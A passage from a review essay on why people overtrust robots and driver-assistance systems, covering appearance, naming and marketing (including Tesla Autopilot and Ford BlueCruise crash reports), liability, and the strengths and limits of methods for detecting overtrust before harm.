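The only measurements of people in the study come from Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of experiments on trust in robots. Kalluri compared the program's correlations between trust and eight other factors with those in the meta-analysis, and four of the eight fell within its margins of error. The program also got the order of the factors roughly right. It is therefore a reasonable tool for working out what a set of assumptions implies, but it can't show that people overtrust unreliable robots.

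### Appearance and expectations

Experience can't explain why an evacuee trusts a robot they have just met. Malle, Fischer and colleagues argue in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that people often expect too much of robots because of superficial features. For example, a person who follows a speaker's gaze is usually attending to the same thing and understands what the speaker is talking about, but a robot can follow a gaze with a simple algorithm and no such understanding.

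People also infer one ability from another. A robot that can entertain or tutor a child may be unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. A person who can teach can also notice an emergency, so parents may not think to ask whether the robot can. Malle and colleagues add that arms, fingers and a torso lead people to expect that a robot can perceive, learn and act, while skin, eyelashes and clothes suggest feelings and even a sense of right and wrong.

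This resembles the ripple effect, since in both cases a person extends trust from an ability they have seen to one they haven't. But Itoh's drivers extended trust from an easy version of a task to a harder one, whereas the parent extends it from one task to a separate one, and may do so within minutes of meeting the robot.

Malle and colleagues write that robots have no more knowledge to share than Wikipedia, but this is out of date. Robots can now run on language models that follow instructions and answer questions well, so it is safer than it was to infer understanding from fluent speech. It is no safer to infer physical skill, and a robot that converses well may now mislead people about what its hands can do more than an awkward one would.

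People can respond socially to a robot without holding a mistaken belief about it. They may return its greeting to be polite or to play along. The same person may react differently over time, and lonely people respond differently from others.

Aroyo and colleagues consider making robots look less human too simple a solution, because people can also trust a machine-like robot too much if they think that machines are more capable and less biased than humans. A robot that looks more like a person might remind them that it can make mistakes. Designers would therefore need to know whether people wrongly believe that the robot means well, which human features may encourage, or that it is never wrong, which a machine-like appearance may encourage.

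The obvious alternative is to tell people what the robot can and can't do. Malle and colleagues doubt that this will work, because people don't read manuals, and because a machine that moves by itself, has eyes and talks will prompt the same inferences even in people who do. They cite a study in which children who had seen how a robot worked mechanically still treated it as socially as other children did. This is weak evidence that information fails to correct beliefs about capability, because a child can know that a robot is a machine and still enjoy talking to it. Malle and colleagues rightly say that experiments could settle the question.

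### Names and marketing

A product's name can create an expectation before anyone uses it. The best-documented case is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering within a lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the US road-safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489, for instance because data were missing or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

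NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes with suitable data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact. In 82 per cent of 135 crashes, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. The document also criticises Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control and may "invite drivers to overly trust the automation". Other manufacturers generally use more cautious words, such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

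The criticism of the name is plausible, but the crash data don't test it. They show that drivers failed to act in time, which could be because they expected the car to brake or because they weren't looking. Autopilot also differed from its competitors in more than its name. NHTSA found that it resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched off its automatic steering when they did, which may have discouraged them from taking part in the driving. Its checks on driver attention were also weak.

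Ullrich and colleagues describe a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car. He admitted that he hadn't been concentrating, and had assumed from the company's promotion that the car was self-driving. Other customers reported that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. These customers had an interest in blaming the company, but a demonstration like that would mislead most people.

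Similar crashes happen in cars whose automation has a more modest name. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) reports on two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. In San Antonio, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a stationary car, and the Ford hit the stationary car at about 75 mph. Neither the driver nor the system had braked. In a very similar crash in Philadelphia, the driver was drunk and speeding.

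The NTSB attributes both crashes partly to overreliance. The name "BlueCruise" doesn't promise a car that drives itself, so a misleading name isn't necessary for overreliance, although permission to let go of the wheel may suggest self-driving as strongly as a name would. Both Ford drivers were probably distracted by a screen or a phone, whereas Itoh's drivers were watching the road. A distracted driver may know that the car could miss a stationary vehicle, so the findings are stronger evidence of overreliance than of overtrust.

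Regulators have acted on Tesla's marketing without waiting for proof that it caused crashes. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports a ruling that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The state gave Tesla 60 days to change its use of "autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in California. According to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026), Tesla made changes that satisfied the regulators, who dropped the suspension in February.

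In October 2026 Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but it kept the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help the system win approval.

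Researchers could use the change to test the effect of a name. They could ask European drivers and American drivers of similar cars what they expect the system to do, and compare the answers. Because roads, laws and earlier publicity also differ between the two places, it might be better to run a simpler experiment in which people read the same description of a system under one name or the other and then answer questions about its limits.

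Linking a particular belief to a particular advertisement is harder. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a US appeals court broke up a class action by customers who claimed Tesla had deceived them, because it found no proof that they had all seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware. Researchers face a similar problem, because drivers also pick up expectations from salespeople, friends and online videos. Videos of people playing games at the wheel mostly come from drivers who came to no harm.

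### The social and legal setting

These influences lie outside the driver and the car, and Aroyo and colleagues argue that research on overtrust should cover them too. Their agenda came out of an online workshop in September 2020 with about 25 participants from fields including law, philosophy and robotics. Its six topics are a shared definition, deception by robots, human-like design, the wider system around a robot, legal liability, and education. Because the agenda lists questions that a small group thought urgent, its value depends on whether they help to explain cases that a model of one person and one machine doesn't.

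The wider system around a robot seems to contribute to overtrust. People often trust a service because of the institutions behind it, as when they buy from an unfamiliar website because they believe online shopping has adequate safeguards. Aroyo and colleagues suggest that someone who is sceptical of a country's healthcare may be sceptical of its healthcare robots as well. By the same reasoning, a patient who trusts a hospital may trust its robot before seeing how well it works. The volunteers in the fire-alarm experiment may likewise have trusted the robot because they trusted the university.

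Both drivers and manufacturers can be liable for accidents. Aroyo and colleagues cite Belgium's highway code, which requires drivers to be able to carry out the necessary driving actions at all times. A driver who believes an advertisement and stops paying attention can therefore be at fault. Under European product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer that advertises its system as safe and trustworthy raises those expectations, and so may become liable for more accidents.

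In principle this gives companies a reason to describe their products modestly, but the reason may be weak if extra sales are worth more than the occasional claim. Aroyo and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how much liability makes people more careful. They also point out a conflict in the law's aims. Drivers lose much of the benefit of an automated car if they must supervise it as closely as an ordinary one, but if they may stop supervising it, somebody else has to pay when it fails.

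Aroyo and colleagues ask whether passengers in autonomous vehicles should have special training, and suggest that manuals warn about overtrust. The pet-feeding experiment gives some reason to doubt written warnings, since the effect of bad reviews wore off within a week. Itoh's drivers learned more from crashing, at least for their next several drives. A short simulator lesson in which the car ahead changes lanes and the cruise control drives on towards a queue of stopped cars might therefore teach drivers more than a page in the manual. The lesson would also have to be repeated if the effect of a bad experience fades over several weeks of uneventful driving as quickly as the effect of a bad demonstration did.

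## Detecting overtrust before harm

A simulator lesson helps most if drivers take it before they encounter a queue of stopped cars, so the drivers who need it must be identified beforehand. A detector needs an estimate of how much a person trusts or relies on the system, an estimate of what the system can do at that moment, and a rule for deciding when the gap between the two estimates is large enough to act on.

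### What a detector has to compare

Each account of overtrust implies a different detector:

| Account | What to estimate about the person | What to compare it with | When to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust beyond capability | The success rate they expect in a given situation | The system's real success rate there | They expect more than the system achieves |
| Misjudged risk | The loss and the chance of failure they expect | The real loss and chance of failure | They perceive less risk than there is |
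| Misplaced reliance | Whether they are relying on the system now | Whether they should be | They rely on it when they shouldn't |

Monitoring a person's beliefs about a system can reveal overtrust earlier than monitoring their reliance on it, but beliefs are much harder to observe. For example, a driver following a moving lorry may wrongly believe that the cruise control brakes for stationary cars. Monitoring beliefs could reveal the mistake on the first day, but monitoring reliance would reveal nothing until the driver approached a queue, because relying on the cruise control behind a moving lorry is fine. However, only monitoring reliance would detect a driver who knows the system's limit and picks up a phone anyway.

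Measuring how well the system performs is also difficult. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explains that measuring calibration directly requires independent evidence of that performance. The study had no such evidence, so participants judged whether their own trust was appropriate. Those judgments can't reliably reveal overtrust, since people who trust a system too much usually think they trust it the right amount.

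A robot might estimate its own capability from moment to moment. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that looks for precursors, or early signs of an accident, and uses them to update an accident probability $P(t)$. It then calculates

$$T(t) = 1 - P(t)$$

and behaves more cautiously as $T$ falls. The paper calls $T$ "trust", but it is the robot's confidence in its own safe operation and doesn't depend on what any person believes. A detector could compare it with a person's expectations.

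A robot's confidence can help detect overtrust only if it is accurate. A cruise control that filters out stationary objects would still report high confidence as it approached stopped traffic, and a driver who trusted it would be confident too. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends checking a robot's confidence estimates against how often the robot is right.

### Asking people

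The simplest way to estimate trust is to ask people, but their answers depend on when they are asked. A questionnaire given before people use a system, like the survey by Beltrão and colleagues, can record only their expectations of it. That survey was also less precise than its seven possible answers suggest. In one of its two samples, people who chose neighbouring answers did not always differ significantly in their scores on a longer trust questionnaire, so the researchers merged the seven answers into four.

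People asked afterwards whether they trusted a robot may give the answer that fits what they did or sounds best. In an online maze experiment by Wagner and Robinette, nine of 120 participants reported trusting a robot that had moved away from a visible exit and then stopped. Wagner and Robinette suggest these nine were giving a socially desirable answer.

Asking people about their trust during use avoids some of these problems. Ullrich and colleagues recorded rising trust for three weeks before their pet-feeding robot failed, but the ratings didn't show whether that trust was too high. Frequent questions also interrupt people, and Wacquez and colleagues note that asking someone directly whether they trust a robot can put them on the spot.

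*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* recommends recording people's behaviour in the same sessions as their estimates of what a robot can do, because ratings often don't match behaviour. The behaviour to record includes how often people intervene, avoid the robot unnecessarily or pull away to protect themselves.

A car could prompt a new owner to say whether it will brake for a stopped lorry. This takes little effort, requires no probabilities and can reveal a mistaken belief before the first journey. But it finds only the mistakes that somebody thought to ask about, and a driver who answers correctly may still expect the car to behave differently on the road.

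### Watching where people look

A camera can track a driver's gaze without interrupting the driver. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that people in a driving simulator who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. Gaze is therefore some evidence of trust, although drivers also look away because they are bored or tired.

To judge whether drivers look too little, a researcher needs to know how much checking the situation requires, as Moray and Inagaki argued about complacency. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* instead models where drivers typically looked before and after switching off Autopilot themselves, based on 290 such occasions in non-critical situations. A car could use such a model to notice a driver who looks away more than usual. But if most drivers look away too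 much, the car would not flag a typical driver.

Looking at the road isn't enough either. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports on three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then left the lane and revealed an obstacle, much as in Itoh's simulator. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) charts the trust ratings of 76 drivers, 21 of whom (28 per cent) crashed.

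The researchers had told drivers about the automation's limitations and their duty to supervise it, and drivers who looked away received reminders. Many still crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that a key part of driver engagement is understanding the need to act. Looking at a threat and holding the wheel do not guarantee that understanding.

The main weakness of driver-monitoring systems, which use cameras or steering-wheel sensors to check that a driver is attentive, is that they detect inattention but not mistaken belief. They could help people like the two Ford drivers in the NTSB's report, who were probably looking at a screen or a phone, but a driver who watches an obstacle and waits for the car to brake would pass every check. NHTSA was still right to criticise Autopilot's weak attention checks, because inattention is dangerous whatever causes it.

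A driver's earlier behaviour may give a better clue. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from the complete drives of 54 participants in the test-track experiments to develop an algorithm for predicting who would crash. It identified three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), a patent application, describes a car that measures how much visual attention the driver pays to the road ahead and compares it with a threshold to estimate the risk that the driver expects more than the car can do. Because this method infers belief from attention, it will sometimes confuse a distracted driver with one who overestimates the car.

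### Takeover timing

Drivers also show what they expect by how late they brake or steer. A car could record a trend like the one in Itoh's simulator, where most drivers braked later and later in the gentle drives, before anything went wrong. However, braking late is sensible where the car handles the situation well, so the trend shows growing reliance but not necessarily overtrust.

The difference becomes clear only when the car can't handle a situation, and by then there is little time. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 G needs about 56 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary car 80 metres away, the driver has to start braking within 0.9 seconds. A system that waited to see whether the driver reacted would have almost no time to warn them.

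*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) studies silent failures, in which the automation stops coping without alerting the driver. In a simulator, the researchers tested several interfaces meant to help drivers understand what was about to happen, varying the lighting and the visibility of the hazard. Their models suggest that the interfaces affected takeovers indirectly, through drivers' awareness of the situation. This is a reason to improve drivers' understanding beforehand instead of waiting to time their reactions.

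If a car recognises early enough that it is reaching a limit, it can ask the driver to take over without anyone estimating the driver's trust. Detecting overtrust is most useful when the car doesn't recognise the limit, but then the car also can't tell that the driver should stop relying on it. Engineers can partly solve this problem because they know some limits in advance. For example, a car that never brakes for stationary vehicles can check whether its driver expects it to, even when there are none around.

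### Body signals

Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity provide a continuous signal that people can't easily fake. Wacquez and colleagues (2025) cite experiments that achieved 68 per cent accuracy in recognising trust from heart rate and its variability, and 69 per cent from changes in skin conductance. Another classifier used facial features to distinguish trust from mistrust with 84 per cent accuracy.

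*PPTP* (2025) combines body signals with data on how well the person and the robot perform together. It classified trust into three levels with over 80 per cent accuracy, and into seven levels with 74.3 per cent. The seven-level result is more impressive, since guessing among seven equally common levels would be right only about 14 per cent of the time.

All of these figures are for recognising trust, not overtrust. Someone who is calm beside a reliable robot and someone who is calm beside an unreliable one might have the same heart rate. To tell them apart, a detector would also need to know how reliable each robot was. Physiological signals also respond to many things besides trust. An evacuee hurrying through smoke will have a fast pulse whatever they think of the guide robot.

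Physiological signals may also come too late to detect overtrust. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) divided people's heart rate and skin responses into ten-second intervals while they watched a video of an automated drive. The responses of groups with different prior perceptions of risk diverged when the car began to make navigation errors. This is useful for detecting a loss of trust, but an overtrust detector needs a signal from the uneventful minutes before the error, when a person who trusts the car too much has no reason to be alarmed.

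### A robot that models the person

Under the risk account, a robot must estimate how much a person thinks they could lose and how likely they think failure is. Wagner and colleagues propose building their outcome matrix into the robot. The robot would use the matrix to work out what the person could lose, predict the person's actions from past interactions, and recognise when the person chose an action that left them dependent on the robot.

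They tested part of this with a small humanoid robot, a NAO, in an investment game. In each round, the robot could invest up to four chips, the investment tripled, and the human partner decided how much to return. An experimenter played all ten partners in different costumes and followed a script. Some partners were scripted to return everything in the sixth round to signal trust.

Without the framework, the robot missed the signal. The partner then returned less, and the game settled into rounds in which the robot invested one chip and earned four, while the partner earned two. With the framework, the robot detected that the return was larger than it had predicted, checked whether the situation met the conditions for trust, and invested four chips. Each player then earned six chips a round.

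The game shows that a robot can recognise one scripted act of trust and respond in a way that benefits both sides. It doesn't test whether a robot can recognise overtrust, which would also require comparing the person's estimate of the risk with the actual risk. The framework also failed to predict what people did in the fire-alarm experiment. After getting lost, a robot using the framework there would have predicted that people would refuse its directions, so it would have had no reason to warn them.

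It might be easier to record what each person has seen the system do. A car could log, for example, that its driver had experienced 60 gentle slowdowns and no hard ones, and explain its braking limit before the driver had reason to assume there wasn't one.

### Adaptive trust calibration

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid measuring trust directly. They infer it from whether a person chooses to use a machine or do the task themselves. Their method uses four probabilities:

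- $P_{auto}$ is the chance that the machine will succeed.
- $P_{trust}$ is the person's estimate of $P_{auto}$.
- $P_{man}$ is the chance that the person will succeed by hand.
- $\hat{P}_{man}$ is the person's estimate of $P_{man}$, or their confidence in themselves.

They begin with the capability account, in which a person overtrusts the machine if $P_{trust} > P_{auto}$. Because $P_{trust}$ is hard to measure, they replace this with a condition that involves the person's own ability:

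$$(P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man}) \;\text{and}\; (P_{man} > P_{auto})$$

A person overtrusts a machine when they think it is better at the task than they are, but it is actually worse. If a person chooses the machine, Okamura and Yamada infer that the person thinks it is better. Determining whether it is actually worse requires knowledge of the machine, the task and the person. Undertrust is the reverse, where the person thinks the machine is worse than they are but it is actually better.

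In the experiment, people flew a simulated drone over a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints, where they either let the drone inspect the road or examined a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and its accuracy fell to 50 per cent. The researchers had told participants that people inspecting by hand were right about 75 per cent of the time, and an indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

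The program responded when a participant chose the drone in bad weather and had already done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. It then gave one of four cues: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea". A fifth group received no cue. Of the 194 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 116 who inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time:

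| Cue | People | By hand, good weather | By hand, bad weather | Sensitivity, bad weather | Correct reports, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

The group with no cue barely changed its behaviour, despite the storm and the reliability indicator. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more roads by hand once the weather turned bad. Only the group with the written message differed significantly from the group without a cue, and it did so both in how often it inspected by hand and in sensitivity ($d'$). Sensitivity measures how well people's reports distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, and a value of zero means they did no better than chance. Differences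 in the share of correct reports were not significant.

The message may have worked best because it referred to the choice the person had just made. The program showed it to 48 per cent of the message group at the ninth checkpoint but only 7 per cent at the fifteenth, when 63 per cent of the cartoon-eyes group were still being shown the eyes. Even so, people who saw the message left 37 per cent of their bad-weather inspections to a drone that was right half the time, while people who inspected by hand were right about 86 per cent of the time.

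Okamura and Yamada conclude that the cues helped people to recalibrate their trust. The results show that a well-timed message changes behaviour, but the researchers didn't ask participants how reliable they thought the drone was. Someone who reads that a choice might not be a good idea could change it out of obedience, without changing their opinion of the drone.

Under the rule, low self-confidence can also count as overtrust. Suppose a person correctly believes that the drone is right 50 per cent of the time, but thinks they would be right only 40 per cent of the time themselves, when their real rate is 75 per cent. If they rely on the drone, the rule classifies this as overtrust, even though they have judged the drone accurately and their mistake is underestimating their own accuracy.

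The rule would also miss some overtrust. Suppose the drone is right 80 per cent of the time and the person 60 per cent, but the person believes the drone never fails. They are right to choose the drone, so the program gives no cue. They still overtrust it on the capability account, and might not check a result that matters.

People also choose machines to save time. Okamura and Yamada expected an inspection by hand to take 15 seconds and an automatic one 10, and participants had a time limit. They acknowledge such motives and suggest multiplying $P_{man}$ by a factor $\gamma$, which would be below 1 for someone who prefers not to do the task by hand. With $P_{man}$ at 0.75 and $\gamma$ at 0.6, the result is 0.45, below the drone's 0.5, so the program would give no cue. This makes the rule fairer to someone in a hurry, but it also hides any overtrust that person has.

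The method suits repeated tasks with small losses, because the program waits for at least two poor choices before it responds. An evacuee or a driver approaching a traffic queue may get to make only one choice. The experimenters also knew, at least roughly, the success rates of both the machine and the person. Okamura and Yamada suggest that designers outside the laboratory could estimate the machine's rate from its sensors and algorithms and the person's from practice sessions.

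*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, which predicts how likely a person is to rely on a system with and without information about the system's confidence, and uses the predictions to decide when to show that information. One reason to show it selectively is that constantly monitoring it can increase people's workload.

### False alarms

In the drone experiment, cues appeared only when inspecting by hand was the better choice. A detector that had to infer trust from heart rate would often be wrong. If few people overtrust the system, a larger share of its warnings would be false than its accuracy suggests.

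If 100 of 1,000 users overtrusted a robot, a detector with 68 per cent sensitivity and specificity would correctly flag 68 of them, miss 32, and wrongly flag 288 of the other 900 users. Only 68 of its 356 alarms, or 19 per cent, would be right. The sensitivity and specificity are assumptions, because the 68 per cent figure for heart rate is an overall accuracy for trust.

The share depends on how common overtrust is and how good the detector is:

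| Sensitivity and specificity | 1% of users overtrust | 10% overtrust | 28% overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 2% | 19% | 45% |
| 84% | 5% | 37% | 67% |
| 95% | 16% | 68% | 88% |

The last column uses the share of drivers who crashed on the test track, where the researchers staged the situation most likely to reveal the problem. The share of drivers about to make such a mistake at any given moment on ordinary roads is surely much smaller, so a detector that performs well on the track could still raise mostly false alarms there.

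Repeated measurements help somewhat. If the 68 per cent detector needed two positive results out of three, its sensitivity and specificity would both rise to 76 per cent, and 26 per cent of its alarms would be right instead of 19 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely for body signals, because a person with a naturally fast heart rate will have it at every measurement.

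People learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, as Parasuraman and Riley described. Or they may believe the alarm and trust a good system too little. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* calls undertrust self-reinforcing, because people who expect little of a robot use it less and so never find out what it can do.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) models a person's trust in a delivery robot as either high or low, and illustrates how hard lost trust can be to restore. When a person with high trust took manual control, their trust became low with a probability of 0.86. After a failed delivery, low trust stayed low if the robot explained or denied the failure, and rose with a probability of only 0.04 if it apologised and made a promise. These numbers describe one kind of task, but they are a reason not to make people take over when a detector finds only weak signs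 of overtrust.

The right response depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With 288 false alarms for every 68 correct ones, an alarm is worthwhile on average only if the benefit of helping one person who overtrusts is at least 4.2 times the harm of a false alarm. A short message may meet that condition even if switching the system off does not. Wacquez and colleagues suggest that a robot could give subtle warnings or ask for confirmation before critical steps, which would inconvenience a well-informed user very little.

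The content of the message also matters. "Do not rely on this car" would mislead a driver who relies on it correctly, but "This car does not brake for stationary vehicles" is true for everyone. A driver who already knows this loses only a moment's attention.

### Telling people about the limits

A company could also skip detection and tell every user what the system can't do. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI system for recognising skin cancer. Participants first saw one of five introductions. The fullest showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the system's prediction even though the skin was the same. Participants then rated 15 cases for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy.

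Good examples, bad examples and a mixture of both made little difference to calibration. Only the introduction that showed the system's limitations had a reliable effect, which was small and appeared only in ratings of individual cases, not in a 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole. Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases.

The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Ventura and colleagues see this as a problem for measurement, because people may not distinguish the concepts. It matters less for the capability account, which depends only on the success rate people expect. Asking about accuracy may be enough, and the answers are easier to compare with the system's actual accuracy.

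The set of cases a participant saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in individual cases, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that experience matters more than instruction. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's trust and the system's performance, and that performance differed between the sets. Calibration would therefore have depended on the set even if everyone had rated their trust at 70 in every case. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is probably a better measure of how much people responded to the cases.

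*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* recommends structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. According to the paper, drivers of partly automated cars currently learn what the system can't do by watching it fail in their first few drives. Structured sessions seem more promising than a written introduction, since many of the drivers on the test track crashed even though they knew about the automation's limitations.

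### Which methods work before a failure

For prevention, a measure has to work before the harm occurs. The evidence on this varies:

| Method | When researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Before, during and after use, though usually without comparing answers with the system's capability |
| Gaze and other behaviour | Before a staged conflict, in the 54-driver study |
| Takeover timing | Mostly during the conflict, although Itoh also found later braking in earlier drives |
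| Body signals | During use, with clear changes once the machine made errors |
| A robot's model of the person | In a scripted game, with no dangerous failure to predict |
| Adaptive trust calibration | After the drone's accuracy fell, but before participants learned whether its reports were right |
| Telling people the limits | Before use, with small effects on calibration |

The 54-driver study comes closest to predicting harm from overtrust. Its algorithm used data from before the conflict, but the researchers developed it knowing who had crashed. With so few drivers, some patterns may fit by chance. To test the algorithm properly, researchers would need to fix it in advance, apply it to new drivers, and count both the crashes it predicted and the drivers it wrongly identified. They would also need to ask those drivers, before the obstacle appeared, what they expected the car to do, because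 a driver can crash by reacting slowly or being surprised without having trusted the car too much.
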